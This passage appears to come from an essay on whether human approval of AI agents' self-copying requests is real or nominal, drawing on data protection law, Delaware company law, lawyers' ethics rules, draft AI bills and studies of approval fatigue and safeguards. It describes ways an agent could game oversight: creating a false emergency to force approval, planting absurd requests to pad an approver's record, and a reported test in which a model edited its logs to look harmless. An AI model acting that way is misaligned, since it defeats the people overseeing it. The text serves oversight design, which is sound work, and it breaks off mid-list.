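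Deferring to the monitor is approval in name only when the approver would accept any request with a reassuring label and doesn't know what the label means. The monitor's label then determines the outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the Beijing rule's requirement for human approval.

### The objection that a better judge should decide

A defender of the employee could say that deferring to the monitor is good judgement if the monitor is right more often than the employee. An employee who insisted on deciding independently would then approve more dangerous copies and refuse more harmless ones. The people whose records the copy can read would presumably prefer the employee to defer.

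Medicine provides some evidence for this. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed up to six fictitious patients each. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that two later randomised trials also failed to show that physicians working with AI did better than AI alone. This may be partly because experts trust themselves too much. Medical Economics describes a well-documented tendency, strongest among highly trained people, to override algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate.

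The objection is right about outcomes, and an approver who overrules an accurate monitor on a hunch isn't exercising good judgement. But a good outcome doesn't show that a human made the decision. Suppose two employees, Ines and Tom, each approve a harmless copy that the monitor has labelled "low risk". Tom approves it because of the label. Ines knows that the monitor checks who owns the account and whether the off switch works, and that it has rarely been wrong about either. She also knows that it doesn't check where data is stored, so she checks that herself.

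The copies are equally safe, but Ines would have refused one that moved customer records abroad against the company's instructions, and Tom would have approved it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out two conditions that explain the difference. "Tracking" requires that a system's behaviour respond to a human's reasons, and "tracing" requires that the behaviour be traceable to a human who understood it and could influence it. Ines meets both conditions even though she relied on the monitor for most of the facts. Tom could have clicked Deny, but he didn't understand what he was approving, and no reason of his own affected the answer.

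If the monitor is better than any available approver, a company could openly decide to let it approve certain copies, such as extra instances under the existing off switch. Someone would have to examine the monitor's record, decide which copies it may approve and answer for that choice. The Beijing rule would need an exception for those copies, but that would be more honest than asking Tom to click Approve and blaming him when the monitor is wrong.

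Following the monitor's recommendation would be harder to justify for the region B copy, even with an excellent monitor. The monitor may give the best estimate of how likely the copy is to escape the company's control, but a history of predicting failures accurately doesn't qualify it to judge whether finishing by Friday is worth exposing other people's records to that risk.

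## How law tells a real human decision from a token one

A court that compared Tom's click with Ines's would find the same log entry for both. Judges and regulators can't observe what a person was thinking, so they look for outward signs, such as how long the person took, what information they had and whether they could have refused. Data protection law, company law and the professional rules for lawyers each have such a test. Some recent draft AI laws use similar tests, though not consistently.

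### Automated decisions about people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone when they seriously affect someone, such as firing them. A company could easily get around this by having an employee click to approve every result, so regulators had to explain how much the employee must do.

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, summarised the British and European guidance in 2019. Under that guidance, reviewers must not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation. They must weigh and interpret it, their involvement must be more than a token gesture, and they need the authority and competence to go against it. Authority and competence can be checked for a single decision, but it takes many decisions to see whether a reviewer routinely follows the system. A company that gets one copying request a year would have too few decisions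 to show a pattern.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test to the ride-hailing company Uber, which had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said that a team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after the software flagged it. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, Uber had not shown that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber gave no examples or numbers of drivers whom the team had contacted after a temporary block and then judged on the basis of a conversation.

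Uber lost this point because it couldn't show that the review by the team in Kraków was real, not because the court found that the team had never looked at anything. A company that relied on the region B click would be in the same position, since it would have no other evidence.

Fountain Court (2023), a barristers' chambers, notes that the appeal judges overturned the lower court on this point and treated the decisions as "solely automated", so a symbolic review counted as no review. If the rule on self-copying worked the same way, a nominal approval would count as no human approval, and the copy would be unauthorised.

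The court had ordered Uber to explain its decisions to the drivers. A lower court later found that Uber had not done so for two of them, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, an account by ADCU, a drivers' union that supported the case.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, just under €825 million, over automated deactivations of drivers. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) calls it the second-largest fine ever under European privacy law. The fine followed complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned Uber's practices between 2018 and 2022, according to *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (Xinhua, 2026).

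The fine shows that regulators take human review seriously, but it is weaker evidence about *token* review because the sources disagree on whether any review took place. Xinhua describes the human review as inadequate, while *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that there was none. Uber has appealed. The fine came about four years after the period it covers. A similar delay would be far too long to contain an AI copy that can make more copies.

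#### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated when there was "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person.

In *Meaningful human involvement*, the regulator ICO says that a person must be able to have real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The timing matters for self-copying because a review that starts after a copy is running can only try to undo it. The law firm Stevens & Bolton adds that under the ICO's 2026 draft guidance, the reviewer should also understand the basis for the system's output.

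The Act made the definition clearer but loosened the restrictions that depend on it. As Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the UK used to prohibit most significant automated decisions, with narrow exceptions. Since 5 February 2026 it has allowed many more of them, provided that safeguards are in place. The people affected have the right to be informed about the decision, make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result.

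The older approach, which forbids the act unless a person has really decided, suits self-copying better than a right to contest the decision afterwards. That right can work for a rejected job applicant, because an employer can reconsider the application, but it would do little for someone whose records a copy had already read and who might never learn that the copy existed.

British employers have had trouble with the test. Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* (2026) reports that the ICO engaged with more than 30 employers about recruitment software and found that they often relied on it without effective human oversight. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) also cites evidence of inconsistent practice. The ICO published draft guidance in March 2026, but its mid-November report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still describes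 the guidance as forthcoming.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems classed as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or policing. Developers must design each system so that its overseers can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

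These duties mostly concern what an overseer is *able* to do. A company could meet them with a well-designed screen, a training course and a stop button, even if the overseer then approved everything. Knowing about automation bias also does little by itself to prevent it, as Skitka's attempt to train students out of it showed.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement where it would be disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the technology's main uses.

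The word "separately" is the most useful part of this rule for self-copying. If a colleague sees that Tom has already approved the request and adds a second click, the log contains two names, but the colleague may not have judged the request independently. The Act's preamble says it could be enough for the system to record the two verifications automatically in its logs. Someone checking those logs would be suspicious of two entries made a second apart, but would see nothing wrong with two careless approvals made an hour apart.

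Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. EU lawmakers have moved to postpone this to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, so the article has hardly any enforcement record. It probably wouldn't cover the region B agent anyway, because moving a company's data between databases is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

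### Directors who approve a sale

Company law has many more cases about people who approve things they haven't examined. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court reviewed a board's agreement to sell Trans Union, a railcar leasing company. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive, had negotiated a price of $55 a share with a buyer who wanted an answer within days.

The board met on a Saturday for about two hours. Van Gorkom spoke for 20 minutes, and the directors received no written summary of the deal and no study of what the company was worth. The merger agreement arrived too late for them to read. Van Gorkom signed it that evening at an opera event he was hosting, without reading it either.

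American courts normally defer to directors' decisions, even bad ones, under the business judgment rule. But the rule protects directors only if they informed themselves before deciding. The court held, by three votes to two, that Trans Union's directors had been grossly negligent in approving the sale, so the rule did not protect them. The case later settled for $23.5 million.

The directors had some good arguments. They were experienced and knew the company well, the offer was almost 50% above the market price, and their lawyer had told them that shareholders might sue if they refused it. The court answered that such a premium doesn't show what a company is worth, and that nothing about the situation justified such haste.

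An engineer who approved the region B copy could likewise argue that they knew the system, that the extra capacity looked like a good deal, and that the agent had requested an immediate answer. Under the approach in *Van Gorkom*, none of this would replace finding out what the copy was. The court also judged the directors on how they had decided, not on how the deal turned out. By the same reasoning, an approval can be nominal even if the copy proves harmless.

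Many lawyers hated the decision, and the law professor Daniel Fischel called it one of the worst in the history of corporate law. In 1986 Delaware began to let companies shield their directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith, and most large companies adopted this protection. Directors still have a duty to be informed, but they seldom pay damages for neglecting it.

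Boards also now routinely hire an investment bank to write a "fairness opinion" stating that the price of a deal is fair. The opinion gives directors more to consider, but critics point out that companies choose and pay the bank, which may earn much of its fee only if the deal goes through. A company could similarly buy a reassuring safety report for every copying request. The report would show that someone had collected information, but its value would depend on whether it could have been unfavourable.

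#### When a shareholder vote counts

Holders of nearly 70% of Trans Union's shares had also voted for the sale. The directors argued that this cured any fault in their decision. The court disagreed, because nobody had told the shareholders how little the board knew about the company's value.

Delaware's courts have since developed this into a general rule. In *Corwin v. KKR Financial Holdings* (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court held that judges should defer to a merger if the disinterested shareholders approved it in a fully informed, uncoerced vote. Shareholders are disinterested if they have no personal stake that sets them apart from the others. A vote that fails the test doesn't protect the deal from closer scrutiny, but as with the Amsterdam drivers, the failure doesn't make the deal unlawful.

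"Fully informed" means that the shareholders knew the material facts. In *Morrison v. Berry* (2018), a case about the sale of a grocery chain, the same court refused to defer to a shareholder vote because the company had left out facts about its founder's dealings with the buyer. The court called such disclosures "partial and elliptical", a description that also fits the region B prompt well, since it mentions a region but not the account.

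The Delaware cases also recognize that shareholders can be coerced without being threatened. Saba Software had failed for years to correct its accounts, and regulators stopped its shares from trading normally. Its shareholders then had to choose between a low offer for the company and keeping shares they could hardly sell. In 2017 a judge allowed a lawsuit to continue, partly because this choice may have coerced them. The people asking for their approval were responsible for how bad the alternative was, even though nobody had made a threat.

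An agent could create the same kind of choice. Suppose it fills a server with temporary files, then truthfully reports that the migration will fail unless it can copy itself elsewhere. The emergency is real, but the agent caused it. An approver should ask what caused the emergency before accepting it as a reason to allow the copy.

### When the adviser gains

The requesting AI often also advises the approver. A lawyer is in a similar position when doing business with a client, for example by buying a share of the client's company, because the client relies on the lawyer for advice about a deal from which the lawyer will profit.

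The American Bar Association's model rules, which most US states have adopted in some form, allow such deals only if:

- the terms are fair and reasonable to the client, and the lawyer has explained them in writing that the client can reasonably understand;
- the lawyer has advised the client in writing to consider getting independent legal advice, and has given them a reasonable chance to do so;
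- the client has agreed in a signed document that covers the main terms and the lawyer's role in the deal.

Fairness is a separate requirement from consent, so an unfair deal is still unacceptable even if the client fully understands it and signs. This supports adding a reasonableness condition to the rule on self-copying.

Courts enforce these duties. In the Californian case *Passante v. McWilliam* (1997), the lawyer for Upper Deck, a new baseball card company, had arranged an urgent loan of $100,000. The directors promised him a 3% stake in the company, which was worth about $33 million by the time of the trial. A jury found in his favour, but the judges refused to let him collect. If the directors were rewarding him for a loan he had already arranged, the promise was an unenforceable gift. If they had bargained with him, he should have told the company to consult another lawyer.

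For self-copying, the obvious equivalent is advice from someone other than the AI making the request. The adviser would have to look at the account and the credentials directly, because a colleague who read only the AI's description would be repeating its advice. The lawyers' rule gives clients an opportunity to seek advice, but they don't have to take it. That makes sense when clients risk their own money, but less sense when an approver's decision affects other people.

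The rule's financial and professional penalties don't carry over to an AI agent. A lawyer who breaks the rule can lose the deal, the fee and their licence, so they have a strong reason to explain the deal properly. An AI agent can lose the copy, but it has no licence or savings to lose. Only the company that deployed it can face a comparable penalty.

### The UK's draft superintelligence bill

In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the UK Parliament. ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The bill would make it a crime to develop AI able to overpower or evade the country's government, armed forces, police and intelligence services. It would also restrict work that leads towards such systems.

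The bill contains no approval rule for self-copying, although Sobel's speech mentioned systems capable of "replicating" themselves. It is relevant because it describes human involvement in two different ways. The details below come from the campaign group ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The text introduced in September may differ, because MPs often present only the title of a bill like this and have the full text printed later.

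#### Nominal involvement in section 5(4)

Section 5 lists dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer systems, manipulating people and acquiring money. The bill is concerned with systems that can do these things "independently". Under section 5(4), a system has a capability independently if it can exercise it while any human involvement is:

- "nominal or perfunctory";
- limited to providing resources, access or execution at the system's direction; or
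- otherwise too little to amount to meaningful direction or control of the important steps.

The region B click would meet at least one of these descriptions, because the employee did little more than give the agent the access it asked for. Under this section, a hacking system would not stop being independent just because someone clicked Approve before each attack.

Section 5(4) concerns what a system could do if the human contributed almost nothing, so nobody has to prove that a particular person rubber-stamped a request. A tester could have someone approve everything the system asks for and see how far it gets. This works for classifying systems, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular approval was real. The bill also lists no signs of nominal involvement.

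#### Bare approval in section 6(3)

Section 6 covers automated AI research, defined as AI systems doing much of the work of building AI while acting with "material autonomy". Intentionally pursuing this would be an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

A system has material autonomy only if it determines or materially influences the aims or methods of the research, and those aims or methods were not "specified or approved by a natural person" before each material stage. So if a person approves every stage in advance, the system does not act with material autonomy, whatever it contributed.

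Suppose a laboratory's AI plans a research programme in 20 stages, choosing the questions, the experiments and the training methods. Before each stage, a manager who doesn't understand the plan clicks Approve. On a literal reading, those 20 clicks would mean the laboratory isn't committing this offence. Section 6(3) sets a condition on timing, but none on what the manager knew, how long they took or whether they could have refused.

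The contrast with section 5(4) would help the laboratory. When lawmakers qualify a requirement in one section and leave the qualification out of the next, a court may infer that they did so deliberately. Courts also tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, particularly when the defendant could go to prison for life. A criminal court could still read "approved" as requiring some consideration and disregard 20 empty clicks, as the court in *Turner v Turner* disregarded signatures that the trustees had given without thought.

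The drafters may have wanted a rule that laboratories could easily follow, which is a reasonable aim in criminal law. They could keep most of that clarity while adding, in the words they already used in section 5, that a nominal or perfunctory approval does not count.

Section 38(5) makes the approver's position worse, because a court may consider a person's approval decisions when deciding whether they directed or controlled activities in the UK. The manager's clicks could therefore be evidence both that the AI was not autonomous and that the manager was in control, even if the manager understood almost nothing. Elish warned about this arrangement in her work on moral crumple zones.

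The bill is unlikely to become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government does not support it, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that very few bills of this type pass. But ControlAI is working with lawmakers in other countries on similar bans, so the wording could reappear there.

### A US bill on military AI

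The US Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) lists the work that must be finished before anyone may give approval. The bill, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June 2026, covers high-consequence military uses of AI, such as support for lethal targeting and some cyber operations.

Before the military could deploy such an application, a senior official would have to determine in writing that it meets the bill's requirements. The official would have to rank at least as high as an Under Secretary of Defense or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They would first have to ensure that the department had completed eight things, as appropriate to the application:

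1. realistic testing, including against adversaries where feasible;
2. a legal and policy review;
3. documentation of the intended use, known limitations and ways the system can fail;
4. clear procedures for operators to override the system or switch it off;
5. fallback plans in case it fails;
6. logs good enough for a later investigation;
7. continuous monitoring after deployment;
8. suitable training and doctrine.

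Each application would also need an identified person, or chain of people, accountable for its use. They would need training on how it can fail, access to the information behind its significant outputs, and "authority and practical ability" to pause or stop it. Practical ability matters because a person with the authority to stop a copy may be unable to find it.

This is much better than requiring approval alone. An official who signed without any testing or legal review would clearly have broken the rule, and an investigator could establish that without guessing what the official was thinking. The list would also adapt easily to self-copying. Before approving the region B copy, a company could be required to test that the off switch works in the second account, document what the credentials give access to, and prepare a plan for removing every copy.

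The bill still doesn't ensure that the official understands any of this. Staff could complete all eight items and give an Under Secretary a one-page determination, which the Under Secretary signs in ten seconds. The phrases "as appropriate to the application" and, for information, "to the extent technically feasible" also allow staff to do less. The official approves an application once, but people may then use it many times. For copying, this would resemble approving a type of copy in advance, so the description of that type would have to be precise.

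### Signs of a real decision about a copy

These laws and drafts rely on a few signs that an outsider can check. All of them could apply to a request to self-copy, but a company or an agent could fake most of them.

| Sign | Where it appears | What to look for with a copy | How someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to refuse | GDPR guidance, UK test, AI Act | A no stops the copy | Grant authority on paper and punish people who use it |
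| Information held | *Van Gorkom*, *Corwin*, lawyers' rule | The approver had the material facts before answering | Attach a long file that nobody opens |
| Time taken | *Van Gorkom* | The approver had long enough to read the request | Leave the window open |
| Refusals on record | Similar to the case examples that Uber lacked | The approver has refused or changed earlier requests | Send poor requests for the approver to reject |
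| Independent advice | Lawyers' rule | An adviser examined the copy without relying on the agent | Choose an adviser who always agrees |
| A second decision | AI Act | Two people answered without seeing each other's answer | Have one person follow the other |
| Completed groundwork | S. 4656 | Someone tested the off switch and planned the removal | Tick boxes for tests that nobody ran |

The legal requirement that applies most directly to approving AI self-copying is authority to refuse, and nothing else matters without it. If choosing Deny only makes the agent ask again, or if an approver's manager overturns every refusal, the approver has no real choice. A job description that mentions authority is weak evidence, since any company can write one. A case where an approver refused a copy the company wanted, the copy never ran, and the approver kept their job is much stronger evidence.

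If the approver lacked important information, that is usually enough to show that the decision wasn't a real one. Nobody could have weighed the second account in region B without learning of it from the request or elsewhere. Having the information proves less, because people can receive a document without reading it. *Van Gorkom* was an easy case because the directors had almost no documents. A board that had received 500 pages an hour before the meeting would have been harder to judge.

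Time spent doesn't show that a decision was informed either. Trans Union's directors took two hours and still hadn't informed themselves. A minimum review time would be particularly easy to fake, because an approver can wait it out while doing something else.

Recorded refusals are harder to fake because refusing a request usually delays a job or annoys a colleague. An approver who has refused several plausible requests has shown that they are willing to do so. An approver who changes a request, for example by allowing the copy but removing its credentials, gives even better evidence, because they must have understood the request well enough to know what to remove.

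But a careful approver who has seen only harmless requests will have refused none, and judging approvers by their refusals could encourage them to refuse harmless requests for show. An agent that learned how auditors judge approvals could also send an absurd request every month for the approver to reject, so that a later approval would look considered.

That last possibility has no close parallel in the older laws. Uber, Trans Union's board and the baseball card company's lawyer could all have padded their records, but they were people and companies with something to lose in court. An AI requesting approval may be able to write to the systems that store the evidence. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless once someone challenged it. If the region B agent can change the log, it may have fabricated even a record that shows a long review, a second approver and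 several past refusals.

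## Measures that make an approval more than nominal

An agent that can edit the log can forge evidence that any safeguard was followed. A company therefore has to keep the log, the approval screen and the off switch on systems that the agent can't change. Other measures can then improve the approver's decision, although the evidence for them ranges from randomised trials to little more than common sense.

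### Fewer and larger decisions

The simplest remedy for approval fatigue is to ask less often, so that each request gets more thought. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that people deliberate more about a few large choices. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, proposes that agents confirm the goal and scope of a task before starting it. The region B agent could have asked before it began which accounts it was allowed to use and whether it was allowed to start new machines. The employee would then have had time to think without worrying about a half-finished migration.

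Many agents already ask for approval only for certain actions. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex and some other programming agents work freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, and ask the user only when an action would reach outside it. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, was designed to ask before taking actions with real-world consequences, require active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and decline some risky tasks.

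Other products let people do more than approve or reject. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets them edit an action before it runs, and Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back to let a user change the details. This would help with copying requests, because an approver who can only say yes or no may accept a bad copy to get the job done.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer whom agents ask for approval too often. The reviewer caught every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. After that, the chance of catching one fell by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20%. The safest policy sent 64% of the test actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent.

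An attacker could exploit this by burying a malicious action among harmless ones. If the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. If it sent only 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. These results depend on the rate of fatigue Turan assumed, so they illustrate the danger but don't measure its size for real people.

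Larger decisions can fail too, because a long plan can hide one bad step. Yan also notes that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. An employee who allows "new machines as needed" on Monday may have in mind something very different from what the agent requests on Thursday.

### A description the agent did not write

Having a source other than the AI describe the copy helps with both disclosure and manipulation. The company's own software can report which account the copy would use and what its credentials open, and unlike the AI, it isn't tasked with completing the migration. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill found that describing the copy this way changed the answer of all 15 models they tested as approvers. For human approvers, the nearest equivalent is the consequence-based screen in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*.

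The copy that runs also has to match the description the person approved. Otherwise an agent could get approval for a copy without credentials and add them afterwards. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal and technical system for governing agents in which a separate program carries out exactly the act a person approved and no other.

Software can describe only what it has access to, which is a serious limitation when the second account is outside the company's monitoring. A better description may also make approvers more confident without making them more accurate, as happened with Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that previewing an action's effects improves decisions and not just confidence.

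### Stating the consequences back

Teach-back is mainly a check on understanding, in which a doctor asks patients to explain in their own words what they have just heard. The doctor corrects any mistakes and asks again until they get it right. With the same method, the employee would have to write down what will start, where it will run and how someone could stop it before approving the region B copy. An engineer who thinks the automatic restart only protects against crashes would probably write that, and a colleague could correct the mistake, which a tick-box quiz might miss.

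*Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies and found benefits in 19, but rated only four of the studies as high quality. In one small study, 86% of patients used an inhaler correctly after one round of teach-back, and all did after a second.

The gains are smaller in the most relevant trial. *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010) reports on 575 patients at seven US veterans' hospitals. Patients who had to repeat the information back scored 71.4% on a comprehension test, against 68.2% for the others, and their doctors took 2.6 minutes longer. Both groups rated the quality of decision making similarly, so better understanding doesn't necessarily mean better deliberation.

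The improvement may not last. In a diabetes study that Talevski and colleagues reviewed, teach-back improved patients' recall immediately afterward but not two weeks later. That matters less for an approver, who needs to understand the copy when they decide. The approver's written explanation would also stay on file for whoever has to stop the copy later.

A bigger problem is that people skip teach-back or replace it with something easier. *An evaluation of the process of informed consent* found that 88% of research staff said they confirmed participants' understanding, but most did so by asking if they had any questions. It cites an earlier analysis in which staff failed to confirm understanding in nearly 83% of 82 recorded consent discussions. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* describes a 2021 survey in which only 17% of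 the hospital doctors who responded routinely used teach-back when discharging patients.

A box marked "I understand" is a weaker check than a written answer, because it records only whether approvers think they understand. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a study of patients in Romania, found a gap between how well patients thought they understood and how well they did on a test. A free-text answer doesn't show understanding if the approver pastes in the description or gets an AI assistant to write it. The requesting AI shouldn't mark the answer, because its request depends on the result.

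### Deciding before seeing the advice

Requiring approvers to commit to a view before they see the monitor's "low risk" label gives them something to compare the label with. This is meant to protect their deliberation from automation bias. Psychologists call this kind of measure a cognitive forcing function, an interruption that makes people think instead of following a habit.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI offered suggestions, some of them wrong. One group had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. Another saw it only after 30 seconds, and a third saw it only if they asked. Two comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation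 straight away.

Overall, people followed wrong suggestions less often with the three forcing designs than when an explanation was shown immediately, but they still followed some. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that lets employees choose their own approval screen may end up with the least effective one. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from the designs than others did.

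*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) later extended forcing functions from choosing an answer to writing with an AI, where the first suggestion can similarly anchor what a person does next.

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had to commit to an answer first, but they still often abandoned correct answers when a source seemed to support the AI's mistake. Requiring approvers to write a reason as well as an answer may help, since they would then have to explain what changed their mind. But a tired approver can still type "looks fine" every time and wait for the label.

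### Waiting periods

A delay before copying gives the approver time to deliberate and makes false urgency less useful to the agent. If no copy can start until the next morning, the approver has no reason to rush when told to "approve within 60 seconds".

The 30-second group in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment is some evidence that short delays help. But those participants could already see the meal while they waited for the AI's suggestion, so they could work on the problem. If the Approve button is merely disabled for 30 seconds, the approver can read email until it lights up. The wait is more likely to help if the approver has something to check during it, such as who owns the second account.

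A longer wait can give people time to change their minds. Many countries let customers cancel a purchase from a door-to-door seller within a few days, and a company could let an approver withdraw approval in the same way. The copy would have to wait until that period ended, because cancelling may be useless once the copy can restart itself and start others. But if nobody corrects the agent's false claims, the approver may just be misled for longer. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI's influence fades, but they measured this after months, so their finding is weak evidence about an overnight wait.

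### Planted test requests

Airport security systems insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary bags to test whether screeners notice them. A company could test its approvers the same way, by making an ordinary copying request look dangerous on the approver's screen. Nothing dangerous would run even if the approver said yes. The test wouldn't make any particular approval valid, but it would show whether approvers' answers depend on how dangerous a request is.

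Planted requests might also improve attention by making dangerous requests less rare, which should weaken the prevalence effect. Anthropic's study doesn't settle this, because it used planted commands only to measure the catch rate.

Planting dangerous requests as tests is especially useful for a company that gets few real requests. If it gets ten a year and plants ten, at least half of what its approvers see will be dangerous. Ten tests are too few to learn much about any one approver, though. Someone who catches all ten could still be missing up to about 26% of such requests, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that 26% to 5% would take about 60 tests without a miss.

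The tests can also be too easy. Approvers may learn what a planted request looks like, and the people who write the tests will include only the dangers they have thought of. An approver who always spots a stolen password may still miss a second account, just as a screener trained on obvious weapons may miss a disguised one. Some approvers will assume that any strange request is a drill. They would still refuse it but might not report it, so the company should investigate every refusal of a real request.

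### A second approver

Requiring two people to approve a decision is a common safeguard against human error, and EU law requires it for some biometric identifications. The second approver might catch something the first misunderstood, or resist pressure that the first gave in to. How much this helps depends on how good each approver is and whether they make the same mistakes.

Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of dangerous commands. Suppose two such people review a request independently and either can stop it:

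> chance that both miss = 0.864 × 0.864 = 0.746

Together they would catch about 25% of dangerous requests, compared with 13.6% for one person, so about three quarters would still get through.

They would do worse if their errors were correlated, meaning that one person tends to miss what the other misses. If each misses a share m and the correlation between their errors is r, then:

> chance that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

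| Correlation between their errors | Both miss | At least one catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 74.6% | 25.4% |
| 0.3 | 78.2% | 21.8% |
| 0.6 | 81.7% | 18.3% |
| 1 (identical) | 86.4% | 13.6% |

The two people's errors are likely to be somewhat correlated, because both see the same prompt and a well-hidden danger is hard for everyone to spot. In Anthropic's data, the testers' errors were correlated with those of the automated check. The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only six of them, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the check's.

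People may also try less hard when someone else is checking the same thing, which psychologists call social loafing. If knowing about a colleague halved each tester's catch rate to 6.8%, two independent testers would together catch 13.1%, slightly less than one did alone. Skitka found that having a partner did not reduce students' errors, which is consistent with social loafing, although her pairs also had other tasks.

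Improving one approver's conditions is usually better than adding another approver. People using the consent ledger caught about 76% of harmful requests. It would take ten of Anthropic's testers, working independently, to match that rate. The comparison favors the ledger because half of the requests in the ledger experiment were harmful, but the gap is large. Two independent approvers at the ledger's rate would catch about 94% of harmful requests, but they would also refuse about 26% of harmless ones. That refusal rate would be intolerable for ordinary requests but may be acceptable for a copy that nobody can recall.

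The second approver should answer without seeing the first answer, and should preferably have a different job and different information. For example, a database owner may worry about credentials that an engineer takes for granted. Blycha and colleagues add that an AI must never approve requests from copies it created, because the group that needs checking would then be making the decision.

### The region B request again

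The company could combine these measures by having its software first check the account, the credentials and the restart settings, and write the description from its own records. The employee would then spend about ten minutes on the request.

| What the employee does | Minutes | What this protects |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the description, including the off switch and the copy's ability to make more copies | 3 | Disclosure |
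| Explains in their own words what will start and how to stop it | 2 | Understanding |
| Records a provisional answer and a reason | 2 | Deliberation |
| Reads the agent's reasons, the alternatives and the monitor's label, then approves, edits or refuses | 3 | Freedom from manipulation, and deliberation again |

The employee now has to write something like "this starts a second copy of the agent in an account we don't monitor, and it can make more". It would be hard to write that and still think of the request as extra capacity. The agent's goal of finishing by Friday comes later, when the employee already has a reason to refuse. They might edit the request to allow one extra instance that runs in the existing account and shuts down when the migration ends. If they still want the copy as first requested, the database owner goes through the same steps separately, and the copy can't start until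 the next morning.

Researchers have tested some of these steps separately, mostly on patients and participants in short experiments. Nobody knows how well they would work together or whether employees would still take them seriously after a year. The company could use planted requests to find out.

The procedure is also expensive. Suppose the company's agents make 400 copying requests a day:

> 400 × 10 minutes = 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours

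That is more than a full working day for eight people, and a second approver for every request would raise the total to 133 hours. If a company required this for every request, employees would soon start pasting in their explanations, and the approvals would become nominal again despite the extra paperwork.

### The objection that agents copy too fast

Some critics would say that the burden of review shows that case-by-case approval is the wrong idea. Blycha and colleagues argue that agents replicate too quickly for a person to consider every copy separately. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* similarly says that human review of programming commands becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

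Blycha and colleagues want the responsible person to write a policy in advance stating whether an agent may copy itself and why, how many copies it may make, whether those copies may make others, where they may run, what they may access and for how long. A separate program would check each copy against the policy before the copy started. Blycha and colleagues compare this to an investor who sets the prices at which to buy and sell shares, and whose trades are still the investor's own even though they happen automatically.

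This is a good answer for routine copies. When a service gets busy, waiting ten minutes for another instance could mean an outage, and a person who has carefully considered a narrow class of instances has deliberated about each of them in the way that matters. But the argument from speed is much weaker for a copy like the one in region B, because the company doesn't need it within minutes, even if the agent can produce it that quickly. The agent's speed is also a reason for caution, since a copy that shouldn't exist can make many more before anyone notices.

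The company can therefore keep the full procedure for copies that meet at least one of three conditions:

- the company could not reliably undo them;
- they could copy themselves again;
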